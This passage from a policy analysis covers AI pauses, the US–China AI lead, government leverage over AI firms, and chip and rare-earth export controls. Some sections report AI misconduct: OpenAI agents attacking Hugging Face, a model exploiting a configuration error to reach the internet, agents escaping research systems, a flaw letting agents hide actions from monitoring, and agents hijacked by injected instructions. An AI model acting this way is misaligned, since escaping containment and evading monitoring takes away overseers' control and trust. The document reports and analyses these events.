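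A six-month pause would cut the lead that comes from computing power from 13 months to 7. If following American work always closes half of that gap, the actual lead would be 3.5 months (second row). If it always closes 6.5 months of the gap, the actual lead would be half a month (first row). A fixed share seems more realistic, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

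The second row could still be too optimistic, because American models and ideas from before the pause would remain available to China. If China continued at full speed for three months while it absorbed them, then at half speed for another three, it would gain 4.5 months and the American lead would shrink to 2 months.

A government could also slow development without stopping it, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may use. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, since each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. A rough calculation supports this. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would reduce the underlying lead to 9.75 months, and the actual lead to about 4.9 months if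 China still made up half of that. The United States would stay ahead, assuming computing power and progress remain related as they have been in the past.

Delaying the release of models is different from slowing their development. If American companies kept building at full speed but tested each model for an extra six months before releasing it, the gap between published American and Chinese models would look smaller. But Chinese developers would have older American models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. The American companies would lose sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

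Delaying a model's release also postpones its economic benefits at home, and it doesn't prevent models from escaping before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them. To prevent that kind of accident, a company has to change how it trains and tests models, and that may mean slowing down.

### The pauses of 2026

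After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, were still on hold, while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

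Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It still released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped training its most capable models altogether. It set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access during training and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

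It is less certain that the company had fully regained control. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

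In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised tasks. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI claims that the new model beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By December OpenAI was again training its best models.

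No published measure shows that the United States lost ground because of these pauses. The December estimates of a six-to-seven-month lead are close to Epoch AI's average since 2023, but such estimates are too rough to detect the effect of such short pauses. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if every American company had stopped all work for that long and China had not slowed, the lead would have shrunk by less than a month. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models changes by two months when Epoch AI changes one of its rules.

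No one can observe what would have happened without the pauses. OpenAI might have released a better model sooner, or suffered a worse incident and had to stop for longer. Other American developers kept working, so OpenAI could have lost ground to Google or Anthropic without the United States losing any to China. OpenAI had less to show investors by November, when Bloomberg reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That was down from a reported target of about $1.4 trillion in September, though the drop may have had nothing to do with the pauses.

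### The dispute over pacing

Dario Amodei argued for a slower and more careful approach in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments eventually do so worldwide. Companies would take enough time to improve their safeguards and let outsiders check them. As Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, this would not mean halting training or technical progress.

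Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. He therefore wants to extend the lead with tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation, to provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but a longer lead would still allow a longer pause.

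The Trump administration rejects slowing down. Trump called Amodei's warnings "a hoax". His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had already said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also argue that American restraint helps China. David Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

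Sacks is right that the American lead is short, and a long American halt could end it. But the shortness of the lead is a weak argument against pauses of a few weeks, or against safety rules that barely slow anyone down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, contends that such rules would have so little effect that nobody can be sure whether they would help or hurt the American position. Chips may matter much more. By the same rough calculation as before, selling China enough chips to double its computing power would shorten the American lead as much as halving America's computing power.

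Others say that the United States can't risk slowing down because China has hidden strengths. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI researcher Zilan Qian examines several of these strengths and finds most irrelevant to a pause. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into better AI without more advanced chips. Many of its best researchers also work at American institutions. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at them in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

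Chinese commentators doubt the motives of both American camps. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, said that American companies want everyone else to slow down but won't slow down themselves. However, OpenAI had already paused once by then and soon paused again, though only briefly.

Qian's main criticism also applies to Amodei. When she asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer beyond "the larger, the better". Without a number, a government can always decide that its lead is still too small. If it speeds up its own AI research to extend that lead, it adds to the danger the pause was meant to reduce.

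## When a government does not control the firms that build the technology

OpenAI itself decided when to pause its training in 2026 and when to resume. A government that wants a different pace, or wants to use a model in a way its developer forbids, has to persuade or compel a private company. If it can do neither, it may lack a weapon its own citizens have built. But if it controls the company too tightly, it may drive away or slow down the people who made the technology valuable.

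### The competence-control trade-off

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that no state can have both the most capable private experts and the most control over them. Control here means preventing companies from neglecting what the state needs and from developing or using technology in ways the state doesn't want. Strict supervision provides that control but takes away some of the independence that lets experts innovate. Experts left alone stay productive, but they may ignore the army or sell to a rival.

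Two pressures affect whether a government puts competence or control first. When technology changes fast and most advances come from companies, officials know too little to replace or closely direct those companies, so they favour competence. They favour control when a strong rival threatens, because they are less willing to let companies make strategic decisions. Johansen and Kruck expect a different approach for each combination of these pressures.

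| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | The state pools its resources with companies | The state builds up its own expertise so that it can do without companies |
| **Strong technological change** | The state relies on companies and on voluntary rules | The state relies on companies but imposes strict rules and penalties |

American autonomous weapons are one test case. In the 1990s the United States spent about 13 times as much on defence as China, AI was advancing slowly, and the Pentagon worked alongside universities and companies. In the 2000s the yearly number of AI patents almost tripled, while China still looked mainly like an economic competitor. The Pentagon offered prizes for self-driving vehicles and let companies largely regulate themselves. The Army also relied heavily on Boeing to run Future Combat Systems, a programme to network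 crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It had trouble overseeing Boeing, which had more skilled staff than it did, and eventually cancelled the programme.

By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much as China, down from about seven times in 2010. The Pentagon put more money into its own research agencies and opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but companies kept outbidding it for talent. In the early 2020s, with rivalry strong and AI advancing quickly, the Pentagon bought much more from companies and tightened its rules. For example, it drew up a list of approved drones, and the government banned exports of advanced AI chips to China.

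Party politics doesn't explain these changes well. The attempt to build up expertise inside the government began under Obama and peaked under Trump, whose party usually prefers private business. But Johansen and Kruck's theory depends on AI having advanced only moderately in the later 2010s, which they infer largely from a plateau in patents. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, the same rate Johansen and Kruck give for the early 2020s. If change was already that fast in the 2010s, their theory implies that the Pentagon should have imposed strict rules on companies then, but it tried to build up expertise inside the government instead.

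The theory is also better at explaining why governments keep changing their approach than at measuring how much a given amount of control reduces competence. The size of that reduction determines whether a state falls behind its rivals, and it varies a lot between cases.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, started working in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. A Russian cyberattack had just disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network, and Ukraine's army soon depended on Starlink. SpaceX decided where the service worked and how soldiers could use it.

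In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they lost their Starlink connection on the way. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage had never been on there, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk said that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to extend coverage, but none came.

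A more serious allegation is that Musk cut Starlink coverage in places where it was already working. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that he had done so in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said that troops then failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine still recaptured Beryslav in November 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

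SpaceX limited the military use of Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with it. Ukraine was still far better off with a service it didn't control than with none. The restrictions reduced the advantage Ukraine got from Starlink, mostly when it was attacking. Elon Musk said he feared Russian escalation, and the restrictions may have made that less likely, but no one can verify this.

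The trade-off between government control and innovation was fairly mild in this case. The Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in June 2023, and SpaceX developed a separate military service, Starshield, that gives government customers more say over its use. Neither step seems to have made SpaceX less inventive. SpaceX's control of the network also helped Ukraine later. In February 2026 the company and the Ukrainian defence ministry began registering approved terminals, which cut off many that Russian units had been using.

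### Anthropic and the Department of War

SpaceX's limits affected a foreign army, but Anthropic's affected its own government, which had been using the company's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

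Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Department of War that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

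On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws. Two days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 1 September.

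In mid-July, several of the largest contractors received an Air Force letter telling them to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by a set date. About a month later, the Pentagon told them they didn't have to do so immediately, though this could change with the litigation, according to a New York Times report relayed by ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026).

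Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | The designation was illegal | The designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
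| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The department had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Judge Rita Lin in California found that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not access, change or shut it down, or see what the department asked it. The limits on military use were only promises in a contract.

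The judges in Washington were more worried about what Anthropic might do before delivery. They held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it under the 2018 law, even if the company means no harm, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security customers.

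The two courts' factual findings are compatible. Anthropic can't access a model the department is already running, but it can train the next one to refuse. The department tests every new model before using it and would probably notice many refusals, although no test covers everything that might happen in a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, so the department could keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law into December. The California ruling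 blocked the wider ban but doesn't require anyone to buy from the company.

### What the dispute cost the United States

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Earlier that year, however, the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic collapsed. The National Security Agency had also kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, on American military networks and those of rivals including China and Russia. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos completely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

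These exceptions are good evidence that excluding Anthropic harmm​ed the military's capabilities, at least in hacking. The harm to other work may be small, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A state with several domestic developers of similar models can lose access to one without falling far behind.

The longer-term harm depends on how other companies react. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats. Some might decide that military work isn't worth that risk, especially if most of their customers are civilians. A traditional arms maker whose main customer is the government has less choice.

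These events fit Johansen and Kruck's theory fairly well. Facing strong rivalry and fast technological change, the department imposed a strict rule backed by penalties and lost some access to a leading developer. However, if Judge Lin was right that officials mainly wanted to punish a critic, the dispute was less about a strategic choice between competence and control than the theory implies.

### China's direction of its technology firms

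Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse government demands. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and Communist Party committees operate inside large firms. The state has also bought 1 per cent stakes, which come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government used its power over the technology industry more harshly than any American administration has. In November 2020 it stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was to begin. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market position, and the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in 2022. It also banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects.

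Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the government's crackdown on the industry. Alibaba's shares in New York fell by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022. But rising interest rates hurt technology shares everywhere, and shares in Meta, the owner of Facebook, fell by about three-quarters from their 2021 peak without a comparable crackdown. Foreign investors also owned much of Alibaba, so they bore part of the loss.

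Harm to new companies might last longer. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using figures from the data provider IT Juzi, that the number of start-ups founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The drop started before 2020, so the crackdown can't explain all of it, and databases like IT Juzi's may be slow to add new companies.

The government later tried to win entrepreneurs back. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. Ma, who founded Alibaba, had largely disappeared from public life after Ant's failed share sale. Johansen and Kruck don't study China, but they expect it to face the same trade-off. This reversal looks much like the changes of course they found in the United States.

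The crackdown mostly hit consumer internet businesses, and it did not prevent China from becoming a strong competitor in AI, where Alibaba went on to develop the Qwen models. A shortage of advanced chips probably explains more of China's remaining lag than the crackdown does. But government direction can set back AI companies too. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the training failed repeatedly and that DeepSeek had to return to American Nvidia chips and postpone the model.

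### Whether the state should own its military AI

Robert Maginnis, who worked at the Pentagon for decades, argues in a Fox News opinion article that the United States should not leave its most sensitive military algorithms in private hands, because no Chinese executive can deny China's army access to AI. He wants the government to own these algorithms and employ its own AI engineers, and he cites the Manhattan Project as a model. He would still ban mass surveillance of Americans and keep a person in charge of decisions to kill, but by law rather than through a company's terms of service.

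Developing the technology in a government laboratory would prevent a supplier from vetoing a lawful operation, but it might also slow innovation, as the Pentagon's trouble recruiting AI experts in the 2010s suggests. The government-owned AI infrastructure that the Trump administration wants would provide many chips, but a laboratory also needs researchers, who could earn far more elsewhere. The Manhattan Project solved this problem by leaving much of the work to companies. The government owned the plutonium reactors at Hanford, while the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran them.

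The government already has some of the benefits of ownership, because Anthropic can't switch off the copies of Claude on military systems. But those copies don't improve, and if China stays six or seven months behind the best American models, a model the Pentagon didn't replace would lose its lead in about that time. To stay ahead, the government would have to keep buying new models or learn to train its own.

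Company limits might also protect an army from its own mistakes. If Claude isn't reliable enough to choose targets, Anthropic's refusal to allow that use could prevent accidents like the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI. By contrast, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations less certain.

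Both arguments have some force. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than any general, which is a good reason for an army to listen to it. That knowledge is a weaker reason to let the developer decide, because nobody elected its executives, and they could drop a limit as easily as they adopted it. The surveillance limit is a separate issue because it protects Americans from their own government and has little to do with how well the army fights.

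### Authority over a firm and control of its systems

Even if the government won every dispute with developers, it might still be unable to control their models. When the appeals court heard the Anthropic case in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so switching to a more obedient supplier would not solve this problem.

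Hegseth could perhaps have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to permit autonomous warfare, but that would not have made Claude more reliable. If Amodei was right about Claude's reliability, the army would then have had permission to use a weapon that chose the wrong targets.

OpenAI had full authority over the agents that attacked Hugging Face but still failed to contain them. If the government had owned OpenAI, it would have faced the same technical problem. The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl and employed everyone who designed and ran it, but still lost control of it.

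China's power over its companies hasn't made their models easy to control. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how easily malicious instructions could hijack AI agents. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as those using leading American models. The US government has a stake in this result, but the center published its methods and DeepSeek releases its models openly, so others can repeat the test.

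### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It therefore deals with operational control more directly than the dispute over Claude did.

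The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds that a company can't contain its agents, the accord gives the government no legal power to fine the company or stop its training. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

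The government could also write the same commitments into contracts, which courts enforce, but these would bind only companies that want federal work. The Federal Trade Commission has punished companies for breaking public promises about privacy. It might treat a false claim about safety controls the same way, but it has not yet tested this against the accord.

Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts stricter rules than these when rivalry is strong and technology is changing fast. The Trump administration imposed such rules on the military use of AI, where a company's refusal could deny the government a weapon. But it relied on companies' promises about safety, because it feared that binding rules would slow American companies and help China.

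## Dependence on technology that another state controls

When the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, it could threaten the company under American law. A government has much less power over a foreign supplier, whose own government may order it to stop selling. A state that relies on such a supplier lacks security of supply, because others can take the technology away even if the state operates it well.

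### How trade becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade can give one state power over another. Both states gain from the trade, but the one that needs it more has more to fear from an interruption. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so an end to this trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more. On Hirschman's account, trade can therefore make a country richer but also easier to coerce.

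In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption harms a country before it has had time to adjust, and vulnerability is how much harm remains after it has adjusted. They imagined two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil. A price rise hurts both at first, but if only one can switch to domestic fuel at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Import share alone is therefore a poor guide to a supplier's power.

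Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) examines dependence across whole networks. Many networks have a handful of hubs that almost everyone uses but few states control. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, or use it as a chokepoint by cutting others off. One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks about international payments. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

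### The price of a cut-off

Suppose that a country produces $20 billion of output a year using a technology, that one foreign supplier provides 80 per cent of that technology, and that replacing the supplier takes two years. A cut-off would cost the country $16 billion a year for two years, or $32 billion in total. The immediate loss of $16 billion a year reflects the country's sensitivity to a cut-off, while its vulnerability depends on the replacement. If the replacement works equally well and costs the same, the losses end after two years, but if it costs $1 billion a year more, the country keeps paying that extra amount. The $32 billion figure assumes that the replacement arrives all at once at the end of the two years. If it arrived steadily over that period, the country would lose only $16 billion in total.

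If the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, the expected loss is 0.05 × $32 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. A large stockpile or second source that removes the whole loss is therefore worth up to $1.6 billion a year. A measure that shortens the replacement time to one year is worth half as much.

This sum leaves out what a supplier can get by threatening a cut-off. Suppose the supplier's government demands a concession that would cost the country $10 billion. The country does better to give in if it thinks refusing has more than a 10/32 chance, or about 31 per cent, of causing a cut-off. If it gives in, the supply continues, so a calculation based only on actual cut-offs records no loss. The supplier's government can then make another demand, because the country is still just as dependent.

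Insurance also protects against threats. With a stockpile that reduced the loss from a cut-off to $8 billion, the country would refuse the demand even if it were certain the supplier would carry out the threat. If it expected one such demand every ten years, avoiding them would be worth another $1 billion a year.

### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it added less capable chips and more types of machine, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to prevent resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The United States could not control the supply of machines by itself, because the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies make many of the most important ones.

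In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which expanded the chip controls and required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners for which officials would normally approve this licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

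In January 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was significantly better than the chips China could get at home, though it was not Nvidia's best, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). But by then Beijing had told its biggest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to almost nothing within a few years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

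Some of the demand moved abroad, because Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in foreign data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule that requires a licence to supply any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than about 760 H200s provide.

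The rule also uses the other power Farrell and Newman described, the power to watch. Exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia may also need American permission to take on a new Chinese customer, even if the customer would use chips the centre installed years ago.

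China remains short of computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by October 2026 is thought to have used as many as 10²⁶ calculations in training, and the largest used about a fifth of that. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage puts their country roughly two years behind. But Chinese models trail American ones by much less than two years, so the controls have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its AI. Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage, because it now discourages companies from buying American chips.

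### Chinese controls on rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in minerals. Several of the 17 rare earth metals are used in the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. The Straits Times reports that China controls about 80 per cent of the supply of these magnets, which is also the supplier's share in the worked example. In 2024 China also produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal needed for radars and power electronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

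China started requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, apparently in retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. That May, magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

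On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls. From December, foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to sell certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, or one dollar in a $1,000 component. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the controls resemble American rules covering some foreign goods made with American technology.

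The December rule never took effect. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended the October controls for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

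China thus won a concession with a rule that it had barely begun to apply. How much it gained is less clear. The United States had introduced the Affiliates Rule only ten days before China announced its controls, so on these two measures both countries were back where they had been in mid-September. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the controls had a larger effect and "spooked" Washington into a softer technology policy, including on chips. The timing is consistent with this, as the H200 decision took effect less than three months after the summit. But the administration had other reasons to allow the sales, because Nvidia had lobbied for them and the government wanted its quarter of the revenue.

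In November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The short extension lets China keep threatening to impose the controls during the talks. It also does little for the American armed forces, because China still prohibits exports to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

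### Access to AI models

A company can't stockpile a closed AI model the way it can stockpile magnets, because the model runs on the developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic responded by switching off the newest versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone, including Americans.

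The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. At the rate in the worked example, 18 days without the supplier would cost about $0.8 billion. Most users probably lost much less than the example implies, because they could go back to an older model or use a competitor's.

The order may have done more harm to trust in American suppliers. It made no exception for allies, unlike the licensing policy of January 2025. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, and that a minister from the United Arab Emirates spoke of wanting "strategic autonomy". American executives worried that the order would undercut the government's campaign to sell American AI abroad, according to a Politico report that IAPP cites.

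Chinese open-weight models looked like a way to avoid this risk. But on 16 October 2026 China's government published draft export controls that would cover some of them. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. As ChinaTalk explains, a company would need a licence to export a model's weights or unpublished code if the model met any one of three conditions:

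- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or use.

Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold by October. More will soon pass it because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

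China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development. The ministry says the controls will keep AI safe and under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

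Vivek Chilukuri, writing for CNAS (2026), saw a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, was less alarmed and thought Beijing was only showing that it could stop the flow of these models. These readings are compatible. A licence that is granted automatically may barely burden a developer, but it gives officials a procedure they could later use to refuse, and the possibility of refusal is enough to support a threat.

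If China stopped exporting its best models, foreign users would keep the copies they had already downloaded but would not get the next version. In Keohane and Nye's terms, open weights make a country less sensitive to a cut-off, but the country is still vulnerable unless it can get the next model elsewhere.

### Whether a chokepoint lasts

A state that uses a chokepoint hurts its rival but also gives it a reason to find a substitute. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) describes the alternative of spreading a technology so widely that other countries come to rely on it.

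Whether to cut off a customer depends largely on how long the customer would take to find a substitute. Suppose that in the worked example the cut-off costs the customer $32 billion, and that it never buys from the supplier again. If those sales had earned the supplier's country $2 billion a year, that country's relative gain would last 16 years. If the customer replaced the supplier in six months, it would lose only $8 billion, and the relative gain would last four years. A state that expects those years to decide a war or a race to superintelligence might still think the cut-off worthwhile.

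Critics of American chip controls think the controls have sped up China's search for substitutes. Lawfare argues that the controls reinforce the incentives they are meant to counter, and notes that Chinese cities have been competing to subsidise computing power for AI companies. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), scarce chips also pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and publish them so that outsiders would help improve them. In *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Jordamøn adds that China now blocks chips that the United States is willing to sell, while the Chinese company Huawei begins mass production of its own.

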